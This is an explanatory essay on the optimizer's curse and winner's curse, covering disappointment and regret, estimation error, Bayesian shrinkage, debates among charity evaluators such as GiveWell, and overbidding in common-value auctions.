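# How agents act when optimising against value estimates they cannot verify

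## Estimates that cannot be checked before acting

People and firms often choose by comparing estimates of value. A manufacturer ranks investment projects by forecast profit, an oil company bids for a tract of seabed based on its geologists' estimate of the oil underneath, and a hospital's software recommends the treatment that a statistical model scores highest. None of them can check these estimates before acting. Statisticians, economists, management scholars and computer scientists have all studied this situation, often under different names. They agree that the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value has been overestimated.

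### Options, true values and estimates

Suppose an agent chooses among n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, the amount it would deliver on average, which the agent does not observe. The agent instead has a value estimate Vᵢ, which comes from an analysis, a forecast or a learned model. The error is Vᵢ − μᵢ. A plug-in optimiser is an agent that treats its estimates as correct and takes the option with the highest Vᵢ.

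True value is an average, and a single outcome can be far from it. A well with a one-in-five chance of yielding oil worth $100 million, and otherwise nothing, has a true value of $20 million before costs, although neither outcome is worth $20 million. An analyst who estimated $20 million made no error, whatever the drill finds. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes true value as the figure an analyst would compute with unlimited time, money and computing power. Its imaginary executive has three months and $50,000. The error is the difference between the estimate made within those limits and the true value, and is separate from the element of chance in what the drill finds.

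Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, models this situation in a firm. A boss pays a fee for each new policy a staff member investigates, and each report equals the policy's true profitability plus a random error that averages zero. The boss learns the true profitability only after adopting the policy, and cannot reverse the decision until the next period.

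### Disappointment and regret

A plug-in optimiser, which picks the option with the highest estimate, can go wrong in two ways. Its disappointment is the chosen option's estimate minus that option's true value. Its regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. Suppose option A has an estimate of 12 and a true value of 10, while option B has an estimate and a true value of 11. The optimiser picks A, so its disappointment is 12 − 10 = 2 and its regret is 11 − 10 = 1.

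Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms read the results of randomised experiments, connected the two quantities with an identity:

disappointment − (highest estimate − best true value) = regret

In the example, (12 − 10) − (12 − 11) = 1. The highest estimate, 12, cancels, so regret depends only on which option the agent picks. A correction can therefore make the forecast accurate without improving the decision. Subtracting 2 from both estimates lowers A's to 10 and disappointment to zero, but the agent still picks A, so regret stays at 1.

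Whether regret or the accuracy of the estimate matters depends on how the agent will use the estimate. Regret matters to someone who must pick one of several treatments and will use the winner regardless. But if they must decide whether the winner's gain is large enough to justify switching to it, the estimate itself must be accurate.

Overestimates also cause regret when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are distorted by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than expected, which is the disappointment, and 5 fewer than the box marked 50 holds, which is the regret. Rasmusen's boss has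 the same problem, since the firm knows what its current policy earns but has only a noisy report on the replacement. A boss who took such reports at face value would replace good policies too often.

### Why the agent cannot check

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to check an estimate before acting. An oil firm learns what a lease was worth over decades, and by then other conditions have changed. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, notes that when three oil engineers complained in 1971 about returns in the Gulf of Mexico, the results on the leases they discussed were not all in. A full calculation for leases issued between 1954 and 1969 appeared in 1983, after crude oil had risen from $3 to $35 a barrel, which no bidder could have foreseen. A decision that happens only once is hard to check even afterwards, because a single result reflects both luck and any error in the estimate.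 For example, a dry well does not refute an estimate that the chance of finding oil was one in five. Where a firm can adopt a policy, learn its value quickly and back out, it can check its estimate by adopting the policy, and Rasmusen accepts that such a firm may do well to favour trying new things.

An agent never observes the outcomes of the options it did not take. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses the standard terms of causal statistics, in which the factual outcome is what followed from the treatment a person received and the counterfactual outcomes are what would have followed from the others. When an agency places a refugee in one city, the refugee builds up an employment record only there. An agent can therefore eventually measure its disappointment, at least roughly, but not its regret, which depends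 on the true value of something it did not do. Randomised experiments help by showing how each treatment does on average across a group, but they need many people per treatment and run out of data quickly when there are many possible assignments.

Checking may also cost more than it saves. A perfect check can save the agent at most the regret it would have had without checking. In the example with A and B, that regret is 1, so a check costing 1.5 loses money even though the estimate of A is off by 2. The agent does not know its regret in advance, so it has to weigh the fee against expected regret, which it must also estimate.

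The last obstacle is a model-based evaluation that can be mistaken for an independent check. An analyst fits a model to past data, uses it to choose a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each case), and then uses the same sort of model to estimate how much the policy will gain. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers from a decade of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on model-based evaluation. If the same model is used to choose and evaluate the policy, any error that made the policy look best also enters the reported gain. Testing the model on data held back from the fitting measures how well it predicts the results of decisions people actually took. It does not establish how much the new policy would gain, because the policy is attractive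 for the different decisions it would take.

### Noise, bias and misspecification

Different kinds of error are removed in different ways. Noise is chance variation that averages to zero over repeated estimates. For example, a sample may happen to include unusually good customers, or a test well may happen to hit a rich seam. More data reduces noise. The average of n independent observations has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation, so four times as much data halves the error.

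Bias is error in a consistent direction. In a 1987 survey cited by Rasmusen, 80% of finance officers at large American companies thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high; 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Collecting more data by the same method makes a biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. A record of past forecasts and their outcomes is more useful, because the firm can use it to estimate the usual excess and subtract it. A bias that is equal across all options increases disappointment but does not change their ranking, so bias harms the choice when it favours some options over others.

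Some biases shrink as data accumulate. Analysts usually regularise very flexible models, which means pulling their predictions towards a simple default where there are few observations. With enough data this pull becomes negligible, but Bastani and colleagues show that at realistic sample sizes it can still make a worthless policy look good.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Suppose the true benefit of a drug at dose d is 10d − d², which peaks at 25 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. An analyst has large trials at doses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the benefits are 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24, and fits a straight line. The best line is 2 + 6d, which is within 2 of all five points, so the fit looks good. A plug-in optimiser free to choose any dose up to 10 then picks 10, where the line predicts a benefit of 62 but the true benefit is zero. Disappointment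 is 62 and regret is 25.

Testing ten times as many patients at the same five doses would not change the fitted line. Trials at every whole dose from 0 to 10 would show that the line is wrong at high doses, but the best straight line through those eleven points is flat at 15, so it gives no reason to prefer dose 5 to any other. The analyst has to change the model. More generally, Bastani and colleagues write that a misspecified model stays biased "even with an infinitely large, high-quality dataset". Subtracting a fixed amount will not correct this bias, because the size and even the direction of the error change from option to option. In the drug example, the line is too low at doses 1, 2 and 3 and far too high at 10, which is the dose the optimiser chooses.

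### Unbiased for each option, biased for the chosen one

An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the same analysis on the same option. When an agent uses unbiased estimates to choose between options, the value it gets can still differ, on average, from the value it expected.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options that are each truly worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. Each estimate is unbiased because it averages 10. The four equally likely pairs are (8, 8), (8, 12), (12, 8) and (12, 12), and the higher numbers in these pairs are 8, 12, 12 and 12, which average 11. An agent that picks the option with the higher estimate therefore expects 11 on average and gets 10. With three such options the highest estimate averages 11.5, and with ten it averages very nearly 12. The options are equally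 good, so the agent's regret is always zero, and the only effect is disappointment at getting less on average than it expected.

Each estimate is still unbiased, meaning that for a given true value, the estimates average out to that value. But the agent needs to know the average true value given that this estimate came out highest, which in the example is 10 even when the estimate is 12. Rasmusen describes the effect as regression to the mean. A report well above the average for its kind is more likely than not to contain a positive error, and a report well below average is likely to contain a negative one. The low reports do not offset the high ones, because the boss rejects those projects and never finds out that they were better than they looked. Bastani and colleagues find the same pattern when software searches over whole policies. A method that evaluates any one fixed policy without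 bias still tends to overestimate the policy that the search selects.

### How the idea developed

In 1971, E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in auctions for drilling rights. In a 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance*, Keith Brown extended it to investment projects inside a firm, where there need be no rival bidders. As Thaler summarises it, when a firm selects a few projects from many, their net revenues tend to fall short of projections, even if the projections are unbiased across the complete set.

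Brown's argument bears on the long-running complaint that corporate forecasts are too optimistic. Linder (2005), in *Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates*, reviewed 25 studies, some of which compared the forecast and actual earnings of investment projects. Erich Helfert examined three American manufacturers in 1960 and found that actual profitability was 99.1%, 76.7% and 95.8% of plan. Joseph Bower's 1970 study of 50 projects at one large company found that capacity expansions delivered 60% of their forecast value and new products only 10%. Linder concludes that over-optimism is a real problem in such forecasts, but honest forecasts with random errors would also produce shortfalls, because firms approve the projects with the best forecasts. These shortfalls would be larger for new products, where forecasting is hardest.

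Selection cannot explain all the results, because it only pushes them below forecast. Bower's cost-cutting projects beat their forecasts by 10%, and three quarters of 38 Finnish companies in a 1966 survey said they usually did better than planned. Those forecasts must have been cautious. Linder also identifies weaknesses in the studies. Few firms agreed to take part, which he suspects had to do with fear of losing face, and some researchers measured earnings within a few years of opening, before a new plant would have reached normal output. A firm could separate selection from optimism by having different staff re-estimate the approved projects without seeing the original figures. Selection would make the new estimates lower on average than the old ones, while optimism common to the whole firm would inflate both.

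In a 1984 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, J. R. Harrison and J. G. March generalised the argument to decisions of any kind. They called the realised value minus the estimate "postdecision surprise", so a disappointment is a negative surprise. They showed that outcomes will systematically be worse than expected when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler illustrates this with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

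Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its lasting name in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a Bayesian correction. They credited Brown, as well as Harrison and March, with having "noted (but not named)" the effect, and thought that their own field of decision analysis had largely missed it. Many authors still use "winner's curse" for both the single decision maker's problem and the auction problem. "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" came out a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, with much of the same content. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), one of the later paper's authors reports that it has been cited three times in twenty years, and partly blames the title.

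## Choosing the highest estimate: the optimizer's curse and its correction

An agent who chooses the option with the highest of several unbiased value estimates should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler proved that this effect, the optimizer's curse, occurs under very general conditions. Their correction moves each estimate towards what the agent would have expected of such an option before analysing it. The mathematics is simple and uncontroversial, but people dispute whether an agent who cannot check its estimates can know the numbers that the correction requires.

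### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Call the option the agent chooses k, and the option that is truly best b. The disappointment splits into three parts:

Vₖ − μₖ = (Vₖ − V_b) + (V_b − μ_b) + (μ_b − μₖ)

Vₖ − V_b cannot be negative, because the agent chose k for having the highest estimate. The regret, μ_b − μₖ, cannot be negative either, because b is the best option. The remaining term, V_b − μ_b, is the error in the estimate of b. It averages zero, because the estimate is unbiased and the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. Average disappointment is therefore at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a tutorial on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a similar proof and adds that the average is above zero whenever the estimates might lead the agent to choose wrongly.

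In the earlier example with estimates of 8 or 12, the whole expected disappointment of 1 comes from the first part, Vₖ − V_b. The two options tie, so either can serve as b. If b is the first option, Vₖ − V_b is 4 when the estimates are (8, 12) and 0 in the other three cases, so it averages 1.

The equation also shows that average disappointment is at least as large as average regret when the estimates are unbiased. An agent cannot measure its regret directly, but it can use its disappointment as some evidence of it. If a firm has reason to think its forecasts are unbiased, and its chosen projects deliver about what it expected over many decisions, it cannot be losing much by choosing the wrong ones.

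### How large the disappointment is

Suppose several options have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. If each estimate has probability F of falling below some level, the probability that all n fall below it is Fⁿ. Each estimate has an even chance of being too low, so the highest of three estimates has a 1 in 8 chance of being too low, and the highest of ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

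The expected disappointment is 0.56 times the standard deviation of the errors with two options, 0.85 times with three, 1.03 times with four and 1.54 times with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's calculations, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* cites a figure of about 2 for thirty options, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Because the disappointment grows slowly with the number of options, an agent gains more by improving its estimates than by considering fewer options. Halving the errors halves the disappointment, while cutting the list from thirty options to ten reduces it by only about a quarter.

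Disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures for disappointment in their 2006 paper were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant named Tim Nieman brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones:

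| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, corrected | Figure printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The wrong figures still appear, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes, and they make the curse look much easier to escape than it is. When the gap is as large as a typical error, the agent picks the best option nearly three times in four but still overestimates the value of its choice by about half a standard deviation. Regret, by contrast, is zero when the options are equal, since no choice is then a mistake. It is about 0.3 at a gap of 1 and close to zero again by a gap of 3, because mistakes have become rare.

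All these figures assume independent errors, but estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all rely on a single estimate of the oil in place. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the error doesn't favor one plan over another. If both errors in the example with 8 and 12 always have the same sign, the pairs are (8, 8) and (12, 12), the higher estimate averages 10, and the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors always have opposite signs, the higher estimate is always 12 and the expected disappointment is 2, twice what it is with independent errors.

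An error shared by every option in a group still does harm when the agent compares the group with an option outside it. An oil company that overestimates a field's value may choose the best plan for developing the field when it should not have developed it at all.

### The Bayesian correction

Suppose the true values of options of a certain kind vary around a prior mean m with standard deviation σ_μ. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation σ_V, and both distributions are normal. The variance of the estimates is then σ_μ² + σ_V², and only part of it reflects real differences between options. That part, as a share of the whole, is

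α = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_V²) = 1 / (1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²)

If an estimate lies some distance above the prior mean, a fraction α of that distance is real on average and the rest is error. The revised estimate keeps only the real part:

revised estimate = m + α(V − m) = αV + (1 − α)m

This adjustment is called shrinkage. When the errors are small compared with the true differences, α is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. As the errors become much larger than those differences, α approaches 0 and the agent should expect little more than the prior mean, whatever the estimate.

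The correction works because it starts from the estimates, which the agent knows when it chooses, and not from the true values. Among all the occasions on which the analysis produces a given set of estimates, the true value of each option averages out to its revised estimate. The estimates determine which option the agent picks, so it picks the same one on all of those occasions and gets that option's revised estimate on average. Since this holds for every possible set of estimates, the expected disappointment is zero overall.

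The same reasoning shows that the correction never makes choices worse on average, as long as the prior is right. For any set of estimates, an agent using the correction picks the option with the highest expected true value given those estimates, and no other way of using them can do better on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* makes this argument and notes that Smith and Winkler did not address the point explicitly.

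Shrinkage often leaves the choice unchanged. If every option has the same prior mean and the same α, shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward that mean by the same proportion and preserves their order, so the agent picks the same option but expects less from it. The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 400 with an α of 0.2 becomes 80, while an estimate of 150 with an α of 0.8 becomes 120 and ranks higher.

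Review sites face this problem when some products have far more reviews than others. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) describes how the beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate handled it. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site-wide average, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three reviews averaging 5 stars then scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. This is the same formula with α = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. Ten is the right number if the variance among reviews of a single beer is ten times the variance in true quality across beers. The site did not give this justification for its choice. When it switched to ten from what seems to have been a larger number, lesser-known beers displaced the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

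### Grounded and speculative options

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that ranks 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated its top programme by about 50 lives, or around 25%, and that programme had the largest true effect slightly more than half the time.

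The formula gives nearly the same result. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112, so the highest of the thirty estimates is about 228 on average. Since α is 0.8, the programme with that estimate is worth about 182 on average, and the expected disappointment is 46.

titotal then made half of the programmes speculative, with an error spread of 200. Their true effects came from the same distribution as those of the other, "grounded" programmes. An evaluator that trusted its estimates chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and in most runs this was a mistake. It would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring speculative programmes altogether and funding the best-looking grounded one. After shrinkage, with an α of 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones, the evaluator chose a grounded programme 90% of the time. It now made the better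 choice in about 75% of runs, up from about 30%, and it saved more lives than it would have by always favouring either type.

This result does not justify a general preference for well-studied options. As titotal points out, α depends on the ratio between the spread of true effects and the spread of estimation errors. If the true effects of speculative programmes varied four times as much as those of grounded ones, their larger errors would be proportionate and both types would have an α of 0.8. Someone who favours speculative causes because a few of them may be enormously valuable is in effect claiming that σ_μ is larger for those causes, which the simulation assumes is false.

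Follow-up simulations with the same model tested other ways of dealing with the curse, including making all the estimates pessimistic. With thirty programmes and an error spread of 200, the evaluator had to mark every programme down by about 350 lives to get the winner's value right, although the best programme typically saved only about 200. After this markdown, each individual estimate was too low about 95% of the time.

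Splitting the money between several top programmes reduced the overestimate but also saved fewer lives, because the runners-up were worse on average than the winner. Splitting helped when one programme was ten times as uncertain as the rest and the evaluator did not know which one.

Better evaluation, on the other hand, helped a great deal. Reducing the error spread from 200 to 50 raised the number of lives the chosen programme saved per million dollars from about 85 to about 181. An evaluator with $100 million to give away could therefore spend up to $53 million on that reduction and still save as many lives as it would have without it. Few real funders spend close to half their budget on evaluation, mainly because many programmes cannot be evaluated that precisely at any price, a limit the model leaves out.

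The size of the curse also depends on how the programmes' true values and the estimation errors are distributed. When a few programmes were vastly better than the rest, the curse almost vanished, because ordinary errors were too small to close the gap between the best programme and the next. titotal notes that occasional extreme errors should have the opposite effect, since they can put a mediocre programme at the top of the ranking.

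### When the agent does not know which estimates are unreliable

So far the evaluator has known which programmes were speculative. If it does not know, an extremely high estimate is itself a sign of unreliability. Suppose half of the programmes have an error spread of 50 and half have one of 500, the evaluator cannot tell which are which, and the spread of true values is still 100. An estimate of 200 is about equally likely to come from either half, and programmes with that estimate save about 84 lives on average. An estimate of 400 has only about one chance in a hundred of coming from the reliable half, because a reliable analysis almost never produces a number that high. Those programmes save about 18 lives on average, so the evaluator would do better to pick a programme with an estimate of 200 than one with an estimate of 400.

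Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found the same pattern in models of skill and success. In one model, a success makes the next success more likely, as when a product's popularity attracts more buyers. If this effect is strong, those with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer, because moderately skilled people far outnumber exceptional ones and early luck can carry some of them to the top. A second model, in which random noise affects performance, gives a similar result when the noise is large. They conclude that people should not imitate or praise the highest performers just because their results are the best.

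In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol looked for this pattern in the earnings of tens of thousands of Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. According to the blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, average test scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The models predict this, but luck is not the only possible explanation. High earners may also owe their pay to family connections, or to motivation, social skill or creativity, which the test did not measure.

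Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, apply the idea to forecasters. They argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a big hit, can be a sign of poor judgement, because a forecaster who habitually makes bold predictions will be right about some extreme events and wrong about much else. For an agent choosing whose estimates to trust, a forecaster's complete record is therefore much better evidence than one spectacular success.

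### Where the prior comes from

The correction requires a prior mean, a spread of true values and a spread of errors, and an agent who sees only estimates cannot observe any of them directly. The average of the estimates is a reasonable guide to the prior mean if the estimates are unbiased. The spreads are harder to infer. In titotal's simulation, the estimates of grounded programmes have a variance of 12,500, which could come from a true spread of 100 and an error spread of 50, or the reverse. The right α is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and an evaluator with only the list of estimates cannot tell which case applies.

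Randomised experiments largely solve this problem, because the variation between participants shows how large the chance error in each result is likely to be. A firm that has run hundreds of experiments can subtract the chance variance from the total variance of its results to estimate how much the true effects differ. Hierarchical Bayesian models apply this idea by estimating the prior from the whole collection of options and then using it to shrink each option's estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes such a model for experiments. The prior variance of each true effect combines a scale shared by all the experiments with a factor specific to one, so the model can shrink some results much more than others. Experimenters can also choose a winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with the rest.

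Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu also used a hierarchical model in "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" (2007), for a problem involving many small decisions. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* explains, the agent will face one of several situations, must choose between two options in each, and wants to know the whole plan's average value. Covering more situations does not remove the bias. If each situation offers two options worth 10 with estimates of 8 or 12, the plan appears to be worth 11 on average, and with a thousand situations the agent will be almost certain of that wrong figure. The 2007 paper compared the hierarchical model with a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model, where the true values are known, and repeats the whole procedure on those data to measure how far it overestimates.

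If the prior is wrong, the guarantee of zero disappointment no longer holds. For thirty speculative programmes with a true spread of 100 and an error spread of 200, the highest estimate averages about 456, and the programme behind it is worth about 91. An evaluator who thinks the true spread is 200 will use an α of 0.5 and expect 228, which is much closer than 456 but still 137 too high. An evaluator who thinks the true spread is 50 will expect about 27, which is too low.

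Neither mistake changes which of the thirty programmes looks best. But the evaluator who expects 228 would wrongly prefer the winner to a well-measured programme that saves 150 lives. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that overestimates like this are more common than underestimates, because people who know little about a subject tend to use priors that are too spread out and so shrink the estimates too little.

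Smith and Winkler suggested treating the prior mean as uncertain too, so that estimates shrink towards a mixture of the agent's initial guess and the average of the current estimates. This reduces the damage from a bad guess, but the agent must still decide how much weight the guess deserves. In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and turns to a worst-case rule that does not need them.

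### The debate among charity evaluators

The dispute over priors has been liveliest among people who try to find the most cost-effective charities. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, estimates how much good each programme does per dollar. In a 2011 GiveWell post, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against choosing charities purely by such calculations when many of the inputs are guesses.

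In one of Karnofsky's examples, someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that spending the $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Taken at face value, the guess implies that the person should let the child drown. Karnofsky also worried that if donors ignore the reliability of estimates, a charity has no reason to publish details that might show it achieving less than the theory predicts.

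Karnofsky used the Bayesian formula to show how little an extravagant claim may raise the estimate of an action's value. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Then α, the weight on the claim, is 1/(1 + X²), and the revised estimate is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, larger claims produce smaller revised estimates. Karnofsky applied this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

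The result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim, which is plausible for a stranger's threat but less so for a large estimate based on careful work. It also assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values almost impossible. If some actions are thousands of times better than typical ones, as many people in this debate believe of charities, the prior should allow for them and large claims should shrink less.

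Karnofsky did not think anyone could usually calculate the correction properly. BeerAdvocate knows the average rating of all its beers, but he saw no obvious comparison group for a deworming charity. The group might be other deworming charities, all health charities, or all charitable spending, and nobody knows the average for any of them. He preferred to rely partly on intuition, say so openly, and let others criticise the result.

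GiveWell's later web page *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further. It argues against adjusting a probability for uncertainty and then maximising expected value as usual, because people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind the action.

Chris Smith, who led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his time there, made a more radical objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A "wrong-way reduction", a term he took from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that requires something nobody has. Smith accepted that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of the results. Most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are entirely new.

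Smith did not think intuition could fill the gap. He argued that if Karnofsky could describe his prior well enough to use it, he could put it into the formula. Otherwise, he was exercising ordinary good judgement, and calling it Bayesian gave it undeserved authority. Instead of a formula, Smith recommended funding projects that look good under several models, consulting experts who think in different ways, and choosing work with observable results.

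Smith's main example was mass deworming in places where most infections are light. The case for it relies on extrapolating from follow-ups of a single study, done where infections were heavier and included other kinds of worm. Smith doubted that anyone could do this reliably, however many discounts they applied, and thought that a survey of experts would probably have favoured a different health programme.

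Critics answered Smith in the comments on a forum copy of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). One pointed out that a donor needs to know only which project is best, so the curse matters only when some projects are better understood than others. That is correct, but the curse then still matters for donors who compare cash transfers with research on future technologies, because they understand one much better than the other. Smith replied that the estimate for each project has its own basis and that people do not know how reliable each basis is.

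The same critic argued that any way of choosing has its own version of the curse. A donor who picks the project that looks good under the most models will tend to pick one that the models happen to overrate. This is also true, but the size of the effect still depends on the method. Averaging two models with independent errors of the same size reduces the error by about 30%, which is a sound reason to use both, but their agreement means much less if they share the same mistaken assumption.

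The critic also observed that a prior which is hard to defend is equally hard to attack. Smith's objection does not show that a rough correction is worse than none. Making no correction also amounts to choosing a prior, one in which α is 1 for every option. In titotal's example of mixed programmes, an evaluator who wrongly set the spread at 200, twice its true value, would weight grounded estimates at 0.94 and speculative ones at 0.5, which would still remove much of the error. A rough correction can do harm if it shrinks a reliable estimate more than an unreliable one, or if it is so severe that the agent passes over new options that deserve a closer look.

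According to titotal, GiveWell does not apply a general correction for the optimizer's curse. It considers the spreads too hard to estimate and believes its close scrutiny of promising programmes already reduces the problem. Scrutiny does help if it uncovers errors that made a programme look good, and an evaluator who then applied the full correction would correct for those errors twice. Shared errors also make the curse smaller, so a formula that assumes independent errors will shrink the estimates too much.

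GiveWell does discount some programmes individually. It multiplies the income gains found in the deworming study by 0.13, because the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with implausibly large results. With a prior mean of zero, 0.13 would be the right α if the standard deviation of the errors were about 2.6 times that of the true values. titotal thinks adding a correction for the curse would be a mistake, because the discount already allows for lucky trial results. But titotal is not fully persuaded by GiveWell's position, since GiveWell seems to assess each programme in isolation and ignore the effect of choosing among them.

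In principle, an evaluator can assess each programme in isolation and still avoid the curse. If the errors are independent and each discount equals the correct α, every estimate is already right on average given the evidence, so choosing the highest adds no bias. The danger is that evaluators discount programmes unevenly. A programme with a well-known weakness, like deworming, receives a heavy discount, while one with unnoticed weaknesses keeps its full estimate and rises in the ranking. GiveWell limits this danger by restricting its Top Charities Fund to programmes with substantial evidence from randomised trials, so the estimates it compares there differ less in reliability.

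## Competing on uncertain estimates: the winner's curse

An agent with only one option can still overpay for it when the deal depends on other people's choices. An oil company wins a drilling lease only if every rival bids less, and rivals tend to bid less when their own geologists expect less oil. An owner who knows what a business is worth sells only if the offer is at least that high. In both cases the agent tends to acquire the assets it has overvalued, even if its estimates are unbiased across everything it bids for.

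### Why winning is bad news

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows the amount and each bidder has a private estimate. Drilling rights come close to this, because the oil sells for the same price whoever pumps it. The bidder with the highest estimate usually bids the most, so the winner is usually the one who overestimated the value most. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the severe form, the winner pays more than the prize is worth, and in the mild form, the winner profits, but less than expected.

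The 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell grew out of their work as engineers at Atlantic Richfield. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company had won every tract it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They wrote that a company might feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel ill after beating fifty. In their data, the winning bids in the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled only $370 million. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, put the engineers' argument into a formal model and found that it held far more generally.

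A bidder whose estimate is right on average, given everything it knows, will still be too optimistic when it wins, because whether it wins also depends on its rivals' estimates, which it has not seen. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse therefore does not solve this problem.

### How much to shade a bid

Bidders protect themselves by shading, which means bidding less than their estimate. Suppose each of n bidders has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $10 million of the true value, above or below. On average, n random points divide this $20 million range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest estimate lies 20/(n + 1) below the top of the range. In millions of dollars, it exceeds the true value by

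10 − 20/(n + 1) = 10 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

In this example, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of $3.3 million with two bidders, $6 million with four, $7.5 million with seven and $9.6 million with fifty. A bidder who knows nothing else about the value, and who expects to win only with the highest estimate, should subtract this amount from their estimate before deciding what to bid.

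In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder who subtracts exactly this amount breaks even on average and must bid even less to make a profit. Thaler explains that extra rivals give a bidder a reason to bid more, because a low bid is less likely to win, but also a reason to bid less, because the winner's estimate is more likely to be badly wrong. In the laboratory auctions that economists have studied most, the second effect is stronger, so the best bid falls as the number of bidders rises.

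### Buying from someone who knows more

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman devised a problem in which a single buyer faces the same trap. A company is worth v dollars a share to its present owners, and v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owners know v. The company would be worth 1.5v dollars a share under the buyer's management. The buyer makes one offer, and the owners accept it if it is at least v.

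The buyer's best offer is zero, because the owners accept only if the company is worth no more to them than the offer. If the buyer offers $60, the companies it gets are worth $30 on average to their owners and $45 to the buyer, for an average loss of $15. In general, an accepted offer of b buys a company worth b/2 on average to its owners and 0.75b to the buyer, for an average loss of 0.25b. The owners accept with probability b/100, so the expected loss from offering b is b²/400. Most people overlook this selection effect and reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer between the two should make money.

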